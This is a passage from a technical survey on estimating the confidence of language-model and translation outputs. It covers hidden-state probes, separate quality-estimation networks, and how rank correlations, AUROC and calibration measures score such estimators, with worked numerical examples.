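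The developer has to choose a layer, and picking the one with the best test results would make the probe look better than it is. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training part of each data split. Layer 30 was chosen most often, though all of the last eight layers gave similar results. In many studies, the early layers work poorly and the best ones lie between the middle and the end of the network.

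The choice of token matters more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer in full sentences and compared probes at several token positions. The probe worked best on the last token of the exact answer, which is "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics problems.

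| Input to the estimator | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Locating the exact answer within the model's output takes an extra step, and Orgad and colleagues used a language model to do it. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question doesn't need this step and can give a warning before the model writes anything. But that hidden state is the same whichever answer follows, so the probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

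### From P(IK) to recent probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an early confidence estimator. They added a small output head to a language model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The model answered each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know", so the best prediction for that question was 2/3. They trained the whole language model along with the head, rather than training a probe on a frozen model.

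For a 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. It also changed with information in the prompt. When the researchers put a relevant Wikipedia article before a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78%.

Later studies found that much simpler training is enough. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, kept the language model frozen and averaged its hidden states at the end of the question, once over questions it got right and once over questions it got wrong. If these averages are **μ**₁ and **μ**₀, the difference **w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀ points from wrong towards right. The score of a new hidden state **h** is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint **μ** of the two averages:

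score = (**h** − **μ**) · **w** / ‖**w**‖.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, with **μ**₁ = (4, 3) and **μ**₀ = (1, −1). Then **w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new hidden state of (4, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1.5, 1), so its score is (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the "right" side.

This probe worked well with as few as 160 labelled questions, and it performed as well with 2,560 as with the full set of about 48,500. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of features on seven datasets and similarly found that most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. Linear probes on plain hidden states, or on simple measures of the model's attention to earlier text, were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.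 More complex probes helped weak features but added little to strong ones, and they generally did worse on new datasets.

### Probes on tasks they were not trained on

Probes usually lose accuracy on new tasks, and how much they lose depends on how different the task is. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (school math word problems) and 0.606 on LAMBADA (supplying a missing word). Training on every task except GSM8K raised the AUROC to 0.881 on Python and 0.853 on LAMBADA. It also raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.752, so varied training data helped even on a task the estimator hadn't been trained on.

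Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar limit. For Llama 3.3 70B, their trivia-trained direction had an AUROC of 0.826 on trivia, 0.880 on naming a city's country and 0.770 on Olympic medals, but only 0.499, about chance, on GSM8K math problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the direction with estimators that used only a general-purpose text embedding of the question. The embedding did better on trivia (0.852 against 0.804) but worse on cities (0.663 against 0.732). The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about the model's own knowledge that carries over between factual topics. The study had no baseline that used the probability of the finished answer, because its probe runs before the model answers.

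Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the baseline of the best score computed from the answer's logits unless the training and test tasks needed similar skills.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one rejects the least confident. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on the dataset it was trained on, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The probability of the whole answer needs no training and scored 0.57 in all three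 cases. Across all the tests on new data, the only probe-based method that beat it combined the probe with the answer's probability.

On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 when the dataset changed, and the answer's probability was no better than chance even when the dataset stayed the same. These scores depend on how the researchers judged quality. When they used a language model as the judge, the probe kept more of its performance on new data.

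Some design choices matter little until the data change. A probe on the last layer scored 0.54 on familiar short answers, not far below the middle layer's 0.63, but only 0.26 when it was trained on the mixture of other datasets. Averaging over all the answer's tokens also lost less performance than using one token. Srey and colleagues found that hidden states lost much of their advantage on new datasets, while more compact features, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their performance.

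One explanation is that the direction separating right from wrong answers differs between tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found little similarity between the weights of linear probes trained on different tasks. When they limited each probe to a few inputs, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions, while probes trained on the science questions reached 0.63 to 0.69. The inputs therefore contained information about correctness that the mathematics probe missed because its weights were wrong for science questions.

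Smaller changes in the data do less harm to an estimator. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports only modest losses when probes were moved between two code benchmarks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), by contrast, the average AUROC of classifiers that used selected neurons fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains, and classifiers trained on code did no better than chance in other domains.

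A probe may also pick up how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with a baseline that uses token probabilities and simple features of the question. Each had an AUROC of about 0.68 across questions. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe on the hidden states ranked the right one higher 74% of the time, and the baseline did so 52% of the time. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the unfinished answer was right 75% of the time, so access to the hidden states may have been unnecessary.

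### A separate network

Translation researchers often train a network that processes the source text and the translation from scratch. A widely used example is COMETKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, developed for a quality estimation competition. It works in four steps:

1. Join the translation and the source text into one sequence and run it through an encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages. The encoder computes a hidden state for every token at every layer.
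2. Combine the layers into one weighted average, **H** = λ(β₀**H**₀ + β₁**H**₁ + … + β_L**H**_L). Training sets the scale λ and the weights β, which add up to 1. Many of the weights can be exactly zero, so the model can ignore unhelpful layers.
3. Take the combined hidden state of a special token at the start of the sequence, which represents the whole pair.
4. Pass it through a small network with two layers to get the quality score.

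The hidden states COMETKiwi uses all come from its own encoder, so it needs no access to the system that produced the translation. Its loss for a human score *y* and a prediction *ŷ* is ½(*y* − *ŷ*)². Some versions also learn to label each translated word OK or BAD, with a second loss.

COMETKiwi needs many human ratings. Rei and colleagues first trained it on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, with ratings from the yearly WMT translation competitions. This stage also used reference translations, which gave the model more varied examples. They then trained it on quality estimation data without references, adding 500 rated examples per pair for most of the language pairs that had no official training data. In one version of the model, these additions raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings on Pashto–English from 0.586 to 0.632. Spearman correlation measures how well two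 sets of scores agree on order. The final entry combined six models with different encoders and training. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) used larger models and reported correlations up to 0.10 higher.

Newer systems often start from a general-purpose language model. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma normally generates text, but they turned it into an encoder, averaged its final hidden states over all tokens and added a head that predicts a single quality score. The input includes the names of both languages, the source text, the translation and, if available, a reference. It also specifies which of two human rating methods the score should imitate.

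Training again had two stages. The first used ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts and adjusted for differences between raters. The second mixed these ratings with scores that professional translators produced by marking individual errors. Both stages included artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because real translation systems seldom produce such translations. On the three language pairs with professional error marking, giving MetricX-25 a reference translation increased the share of translation pairs it ordered correctly by at most about one percentage point.

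Instead of training an estimator, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, prompt a commercial language model, GPT-5.4, to rate each translation. They use COMETKiwi as a baseline. Although they designed the system to be cheap, scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens.

### Access, cost and reuse

| Features | Access to the primary model | Extra cost per output | Use with a new primary model |
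|---|---|---|---|
| Output statistics | Its probabilities | Almost none for the top probability | Works at once, but a learned correction needs refitting |
| Hidden states | Its internal computation | One small classifier | Needs a new probe |
| Separate network | None | A full run of another network | Can run unchanged, but needs testing |

Commercial providers often keep hidden states private, so a probe is mainly an option for a model's developer or for users of open models. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the primary model has already computed the hidden states. Training the probe also takes little computation. Cencerrado and colleagues fitted theirs in under three minutes on a CPU, but running the language models to collect hidden states and answers took about 160 hours on GPUs.

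A trained probe doesn't work on a different model, even one with hidden states of the same size, because each model learns its own arrangement of the numbers in those states. In a test described in *CHORD* (2026), probes trained on one of three language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, fell to nearly chance on the other two.

A probe can learn to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained such probes for three models and found that they usually did about as well as probes on the model's own hidden states. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that a question is hard for one model also help to predict another's errors. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own hidden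 states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen mixed results when they trained P(IK) on two models' answers, starting from either model for each set of answers. The starting model made no difference for one set. For the other, the AUROC was 0.872 when they started from the model that had produced the answers and 0.846 when they started from the other model.

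If primary models make mostly the same errors, one separate network can estimate confidence for several of them. The estimator in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) learned from past answers by several language models. On answers from new model families, it did better than estimators trained specifically for those models. COMETKiwi similarly learned from translations by many systems. An estimator trained this way may still miss mistakes that only a new system makes.

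### Why not just fix the primary model?

If an estimator can tell that an answer is wrong, a better primary model might be able to use the same information to get it right. It would then make sense to retrain or replace the primary model, and the estimator would be unnecessary.

Predicting that an answer is wrong is enough to correct it when there are only two possible answers, because the other must be right. With more options, an answer can be probably wrong and still be the best available. If the true chances of three classes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, choosing the first is wrong 60% of the time, but choosing either of the others is wrong 70% of the time. A good estimator would flag the first answer for checking but could not improve it.

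When a model writes programs, predicting a failure can be much easier than correcting it. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of Di Cicco's 444 tasks at the first attempt. It then had up to four more attempts at each, with its failed code and the error messages in the prompt, but solved only 20. The model had proof that its code was wrong, which is better information than any confidence estimator could give. A larger model would probably repair more, but it would still fail on some tasks. The probe's high AUROC means that it could often predict failure, perhaps by recognising hard tasks, but that doesn't provide a solution to them.

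The objection is stronger when there are few options. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes probes trained to predict the correct option from a language model's hidden states. The probes were more accurate than the model's own choices on every benchmark tested, so it would make sense to use their answers or retrain the model to give them.

It also holds for models that predict a number. RED grew out of an earlier method, RIO, which predicts the gap between the true value and the primary model's output. If a model predicts 50 and RIO estimates that the true value is 4 higher, the corrected prediction is 54. Qiu and Miikkulainen report that this correction consistently made the predictions more accurate.

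Some problems fall between these cases, in that the primary model sometimes produces the right answer but doesn't reliably choose it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one their probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tested. The gain was as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model had no clear preference for the right answer. The method requires generating all 30 answers each time, though one could try to train the primary model to give the selected answers directly. The retrained model would still make mistakes, and a new probe would have to be trained to detect them.

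## How rank correlation scores an estimator

To test a confidence estimator, researchers collect outputs whose quality they know and check whether the ones with higher confidence are better. A rank correlation measures this with a single number, which is 1 if ranking the outputs by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by quality, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The usual choices are Spearman's ρ (rho) and Kendall's τ (tau).

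Comparing orders makes sense because confidence and quality are often measured on different scales. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) accept only rank-based measures for evaluating language models' uncertainty scores, because they do not assume that the risk of an error rises linearly with the score.

### Six outputs

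The table shows six outputs with their quality and confidence. Rank 1 is the lowest value, and *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks.

| Output | Quality | Confidence | Quality rank | Confidence rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
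| E | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's ρ depends on the squared rank differences. For *n* outputs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here Σ*d*² is 4 and *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

Kendall's τ compares the outputs two at a time. A pair is concordant if the better output also has the higher confidence, and discordant if it has the lower one. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs and no ties,

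τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Six outputs make 15 pairs. The estimator misorders B and C, and also D and E, but orders the other 13 pairs correctly, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. The share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, or 87% here.

*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) shows that Spearman's ρ can also be calculated from the share of concordant pairs, with each pair weighted by the gap between its quality ranks. The gaps for all 15 pairs add up to 35. Both misordered pairs have a gap of 1, so the weighted share is 33/35. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.886 again.

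The weights make ρ more sensitive than τ to large mistakes. Suppose another estimator puts F above E and D but gets the rest of the order right. It also misorders two pairs, so τ is still 0.733, but ρ falls to 0.829 because F and D are two ranks apart.

Values of ρ and τ cannot be compared directly. If confidence and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. For many continuous distributions with weak correlations, ρ is about 1.5 times τ.

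Six outputs is also a very small sample. Of the 720 possible orders for the confidences, 12 give a ρ of at least 0.886, so an estimator that scored the outputs at random would do this well about 1.7% of the time. For larger samples of *n* outputs, a random estimator's ρ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 outputs.

### Rescaling the score, and Pearson's *r*

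ρ and τ depend only on ranks, so any change to the confidences that preserves their order leaves both the same. For example, one can take logarithms, convert probabilities to percentages or raise positive scores to a positive power. This makes it easier to compare estimators whose outputs are on different scales, such as a negated entropy, a logit and a probability.

Pearson's *r* uses the values themselves. For confidences *x* and qualities *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*,

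*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For the six outputs, *r* is 0.891, almost the same as ρ. Suppose each output is a text of ten tokens, and its confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The probability of the whole text is then the tenth power of the confidence, which turns 0.90 into 0.35 and 0.60 into 0.006. The order stays the same, so ρ and τ do too, but *r* drops to 0.709. Only linear rescaling, such as multiplying every score by 100, leaves *r* unchanged.

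Pearson's *r* also depends heavily on extreme values. F is much worse than the other outputs and has much lower confidence. Without it, *r* falls from 0.891 to 0.643, while ρ falls only from 0.886 to 0.800 and τ from 0.733 to 0.600. *Tangled up in BLEU* found that one outlying system could similarly distort Pearson's *r* in comparisons of translation systems.

Pearson's *r* is more suitable when the score is meant to be on the same scale as quality. AlphaFold's pLDDT, for example, predicts the LDDT score itself, so a measure of how linear their relationship is becomes useful. A high *r* still does not establish calibration, because pLDDT could be 20 points too high for every protein without changing *r*.

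*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the choice of coefficient matters. It compares 32 automatic metrics of text quality with human ratings, using Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, each with four ways of grouping the outputs. On a set of news summaries, each of the 12 combinations produced a different ranking of the metrics.

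They also split each dataset's inputs randomly in half, ranked the metrics on each half and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For correlations over all outputs together, the average agreement was 0.774 with Pearson's *r*, 0.770 with Spearman's ρ and 0.753 with Kendall's τ. Pearson's *r* gave slightly more repeatable rankings, though repeatable rankings can still be wrong.

### AUROC

If outputs are simply right or wrong, the most common measure is AUROC. With *n*₁ right and *n*₀ wrong outputs, there are *n*₁*n*₀ pairs that contain one of each. If the right output has the higher confidence in *W* of these pairs and the two confidences are equal in *T*, then

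AUROC = (*W* + *T*/2) / (*n*₁*n*₀).

AUROC uses only pairs of one right output and one wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one. Doubling AUROC and subtracting 1 puts it on the same scale as a correlation, from −1 to 1.

*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains that computing AUROC for outputs of varying quality requires a threshold to separate right from wrong. If the six outputs count as right when their quality is at least 0.5, then A to D are right and E and F are wrong. The estimator correctly orders seven of the eight pairs of one right and one wrong output, for an AUROC of 0.875. With a threshold of 0.75, D also counts as wrong, and the AUROC rises to 1 because the pair the estimator misordered, D and E, is no longer scored.

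Five thresholds can divide the six outputs into a better and a worse group. From the strictest threshold to the most lenient, the AUROCs are 1, 0.875, 1, 0.875 and 1, and the numbers of pairs with one output from each group are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The average AUROC, weighted by the number of pairs, is 33/35, the same share that gave ρ above. The two match because a pair three ranks apart, for example, is split at three thresholds and so counts three times. Walz and colleagues prove that this relationship between ρ and AUROC holds whenever quality has no ties.

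When quality is continuous, ρ therefore summarises AUROC over every quality threshold that could define an error, with the most weight on thresholds near the median. Thresholds that count fewer than 5% of outputs as errors together have only 0.7% of the weight.

A high ρ can hide a failure on the worst outputs. Suppose an estimator gives the worst 5% of outputs the highest confidence, but orders the outputs correctly within that group and within the other 95%. In a large sample, its ρ is 0.715 and its τ is 0.81, but its AUROC for detecting the worst 5% is 0.

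### The link between AUROC and ρ

Suppose a share *p* of the outputs is wrong and the rest are right. All right outputs are tied in quality, and so are all wrong ones. The usual way to handle ties is to give tied outputs their average rank and compute Pearson's *r* on the ranks. With no tied confidences and a large sample, this leads to a simple formula:

1. Correctness has only two ranks. Linear rescaling does not affect Pearson's *r*, so 1 for right and 0 for wrong can replace them. The standard deviation is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)).
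2. The confidence ranks run from 1 to *n*, with a standard deviation of about *n*/√12.
3. If every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one, the average confidence rank of the right outputs is *n*/2 higher than that of the wrong ones. Each misordered pair reduces this gap by the same amount, and the gap is 0 when AUROC is 0.5. It is therefore *n*(AUROC − 1/2).
4. The covariance between correctness and confidence rank is *p*(1 − *p*) times this gap. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

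ρ ≈ √(3*p*(1 − *p*)) × (2·AUROC − 1).

For small samples, multiplying the result by *n*/√(*n*² − 1) makes it exact.

The matching result for Kendall's τ uses τ-b, a version that adjusts for ties. It divides *C* − *D* by the square root of the product of two counts, which are the number of pairs that differ in confidence and the number that differ in quality. In a large sample, about *n*²/2 pairs differ in confidence and *p*(1 − *p*)*n*² differ in quality. Since *C* − *D* is the second number times (2·AUROC − 1),

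τ-b ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) × (2·AUROC − 1).

Without the adjustment, the factor would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), which matches a formula in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019).

A perfect error detector has an AUROC of 1, so these factors are the highest values that ρ and τ-b can reach. When half of the outputs are wrong, the maximum is 0.87 for ρ and 0.71 for τ-b. When 5% are wrong, it is 0.38 for ρ and 0.31 for τ-b. The formulas are symmetrical, so the limits are the same when 95% are wrong.

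### Why a perfect detector scores below 1

The estimator gives different confidences to outputs with the same label. Among 95 right outputs, for instance, it ranks some above others, although the labels don't rank them. If it instead gave every right output a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0, both ρ and τ-b would be 1. Its AUROC would be 1 in either case, and it would detect the same errors.

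Walz and colleagues trace this to the symmetry of the coefficients, which don't change when we swap confidence and quality. A detailed confidence score can perfectly predict whether an output is right, even though we can't recover the exact score from knowing that the output is right. They note that no symmetric measure can equal 1 for every perfect predictor.

The limit also applies beyond the two-label case. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) points out that when variables have discrete components, ρ generally has a narrower possible range than −1 to 1, and that this range depends on how often each value occurs. This matters for quality measures with many exact zeros, such as intersection over union when a model often misses the target region completely.

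### Comparing tasks with different error rates

Ielanskyi and colleagues report the accuracy of several language models on question answering, constrained writing and programming. One of them, Qwen2.5 32B, has error rates that differ enough between tasks to make its ρ values hard to compare. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to those error rates.

| Task | Share of errors | Highest possible ρ | Highest possible τ-b | ρ at an AUROC of 0.80 |
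|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 4.1% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) | 16.5% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Text that must satisfy set constraints (COLLIE) | 56.4% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Python programs (BigCodeBench) | 82.6% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

An estimator that detected every error on SQuAD would have a ρ of 0.34, the same as an estimator with an AUROC of only 0.70 on COLLIE. Someone who saw only the correlations would think the two estimators were equally good. Averaging ρ over the four tasks would also give the most influence to tasks where errors and correct outputs are more evenly balanced.

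The same problem arises when developers improve the primary model. On SQuAD, the original Llama-3 8B got 74% of the answers right, and the version trained to follow instructions got 94% right. An estimator with an AUROC of 0.85 for both models would have a ρ of 0.53 on the first and 0.29 on the second. It would look much worse on the second model, although it separated right from wrong answers equally well on both.

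If two estimators score the same outputs, each output is labeled right or wrong, and neither estimator has tied confidences, then the estimator with the higher AUROC also has the higher ρ. Ielanskyi and colleagues write that with discretized labels, ρ is "numerically equivalent to AUROC", but only the ordering of the estimators is the same. The values differ, and converting one into the other requires the error rate. With three or more quality levels, AUROC also requires a threshold to divide the levels into two classes, while ρ uses all of them.

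Ielanskyi and colleagues derive how incorrect labels affect AUROC and expect similar formulas for the rank correlation ρ. But changing some labels can also change the share of outputs labelled wrong, which affects the highest value ρ can reach.

### Measures without this limit

For right-or-wrong labels, reporting AUROC is the simplest solution. For other quality scores, Walz and colleagues recommend asymmetric versions of the two correlations, on which a perfect detector always scores 1. The version of Kendall's τ, Somers' *D*, divides *C* − *D* by the number of pairs that differ in quality. The version of Spearman's ρ divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the variance of the quality ranks. Both equal 2·AUROC − 1 when there are only two labels, whatever the error rate, and both equal the ordinary coefficients when there are no ties.

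The Spearman version depends less on the number of quality levels than the Kendall version does. Suppose confidence and quality have a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.6. If we split quality at its median into right and wrong, both versions equal 0.56. With the full quality scale, the Spearman version is 0.58 and the Kendall version is 0.41. Walz and colleagues therefore prefer the Spearman version when the number of levels is arbitrary.

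AUROC is still imprecise when errors are rare. If an estimator scores outputs at random, the standard deviation of its AUROC is about 1/√(12*p*(1 − *p*)*n*). With *n* = 1,000 outputs, 95% of these AUROCs fall between about 0.46 and 0.54 if half of the outputs are wrong (*p* = 0.5), but between about 0.42 and 0.58 if only 5% are (*p* = 0.05). The second test contains only 50 errors, so each one strongly affects the result.

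AUROC can also depend on the error rate if errors are the outputs that fall below a threshold on a continuous quality scale. Dey and Zipunnikov analyse a model in which the predictor and an unobserved continuous variable are jointly normal after order-preserving rescaling. An AUROC of 0.8 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the two when half the cases fall on each side of the threshold, but only 0.4 when 1% fall on one side. If errors follow this model, they are extremely bad outputs when they are rare, which makes them easier to separate from the rest.

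Under this model, an estimator whose correlation with quality is 0.4 has an AUROC of about 0.68 when half of the outputs count as wrong and 0.80 when only the worst 1% do, but its ρ falls from about 0.32 to 0.10. The estimator and its scores are the same in both cases, so a comparison of either statistic between tasks should also give the error rates and the definition of an error.

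## What a good ranking does not guarantee

An estimator can do well on rank correlation and AUROC and still give misleading probabilities, work badly at the threshold its users choose, or miss the worst outputs.

### Calibration

A confidence estimator is calibrated if its scores match the observed rates of being right. Of all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For a confidence *C*, it is

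ECE = E[ |P(correct | *C*) − *C*| ],

which is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct outputs at that confidence. Few outputs in a test set have exactly the same score, so researchers usually group similar scores into bins and compare the averages in each bin.

Suppose a primary model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and an estimator gives every right output a confidence of 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65. Anyone who accepted only outputs with a confidence above 0.5 would reject all 100. An estimator that gave every output 0.90 would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so it would not help find the errors.

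A developer can easily correct the scores of 0.30 and 0.20 by using some labelled outputs to fit a curve that converts each score into how often outputs with that score were right. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. Neither method can rank an output above one that had a higher score, although isotonic regression can give both the same score. No curve can make the constant score of 0.90 distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, because every output has the same score.

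### Rank-calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) requires scores between 0 and 1 and outputs that are either right or wrong. Many scores for language models fall outside that range. Semantic entropy, for instance, can exceed 100. A language model's answer can also be partly right.

When researchers apply a quality threshold, as they do for AUROC, their choice of threshold can change which estimator looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5-turbo answer trivia questions and measured quality by Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between an answer and a reference from 0 to 1. They compared six confidence or uncertainty scores by AUROC. The answer's probability did worse than the other scores at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all the others at thresholds above 0.8.

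Their alternative, rank-calibration, requires only that average quality rises with confidence. Let reg(*c*) be the average quality of outputs with confidence *c*. The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is

RCE = E[ |P(reg(*C*′) ≥ reg(*C*)) − P(*C*′ ≥ *C*)| ],

where *C* and *C*′ are the confidences of two outputs drawn independently. For a given output, P(*C*′ ≥ *C*) is the share of outputs with at least as much confidence. The other probability is the share of outputs whose confidence level has at least as high an average quality. If average quality always rises with confidence, the two shares are equal and the error is 0.

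To estimate RCE, one sorts the outputs by confidence, divides them into bins of equal size and finds the average quality in each. Suppose five bins have averages of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, from the lowest confidence to the highest. Three of the other four bins have higher confidence than the bin with 0.5, but only two have higher quality, so its gap is 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25. The bin with 0.4 also has a gap of 0.25, and the rest have none. The RCE is the average gap, 0.5/5 = 0.1.

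With right-or-wrong labels, Huang and colleagues prove that a score has an RCE of 0 exactly when some order-preserving rescaling would make it calibrated. A positive RCE therefore indicates a fault that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't remove. Huang and colleagues instead used histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average quality in its bin, so it can change the order of the outputs. In one test with GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia, this lowered the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.209 to 0.047.

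The confidence score with the lowest rank-calibration error (RCE) depends on the dataset. For Llama-2-chat on SQuAD, the RCE was 0.064 for the answer's probability and 0.292 for a measure of disagreement among sampled answers. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, it was 0.209 for probability and 0.044 for disagreement.

A low RCE doesn't guarantee that a score separates right outputs from wrong ones. For example, scores could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the chance of being right rising steadily from 50% at the lowest score to 52% at the highest. The RCE would be 0, because average quality always rises with confidence, but the AUROC would be only about 0.507. RCE depends only on the order of the averages, not on how far apart they are, so it can supplement AUROC or ρ but can't replace them.

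### Judges with the right order and the wrong scores

Some users need the scores themselves, for example to decide whether an answer deserves a 4 out of 5. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three vision-language models, which process both images and text, with a person's scores in 14 kinds of task. The models judged answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 5.

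One of the judges, LLaVA-Critic, tended to give scores too close to the middle of the scale. On average, its scores were 1.73 points too high for answers the person had rated 1, and 0.74 points too low for answers rated 5. Scores compressed like this can stay in the right order even when most of them are wrong.

Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction to measure the precision of the scores. The simplest form of this method finds the distance within which 90% of the prediction errors fall on a set of labelled examples, then extends an interval by that distance on both sides of each new prediction. The interval should contain the person's score about 90% of the time. They mainly used a more flexible version whose intervals vary in width from answer to answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the widest possible interval is 4 points.

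| Task for LLaVA-Critic | Pearson's *r* with human scores | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics of images (AesBench) | 0.402 | 2.08 |
| Images from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.164 | 2.38 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 0.411 | 3.50 |

Charts had the highest correlation of all 14 tasks, but their average interval covered more than three quarters of the scale. Aesthetics and infographics had nearly the same correlation but very different widths. Kumar and colleagues summarise the mismatch as |*r*| − (1 − *w*/4), where *w* is the average width. This is 0.28 for charts and −0.08 for aesthetics. The index is only rough, because correlation and interval width are not on a common scale.

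The paper's title overstates these results, because the ranking was not very good either. With a correlation of 0.507, even the best linear rescaling leaves errors with a standard deviation 86% as large as that of the human scores, so one would expect wide intervals.

Some of the error may also come from the human scores, since only one person rated each answer. On image captions with scores averaged over several raters, the same judge had a correlation of 0.906 and an average interval width of 0.68. But captioning was also a single, well-defined task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better ratings. Kumar and colleagues suggest asking a judge to compare pairs of answers when its intervals are wide.

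### Rejecting the least confident outputs

When people use confidence to withhold outputs, they care about the quality of the outputs that remain. A risk-coverage curve shows this by plotting the risk among accepted outputs against the fraction accepted. When quality is graded from 0 to 1, the risk can be 1 minus the average quality of the accepted outputs.

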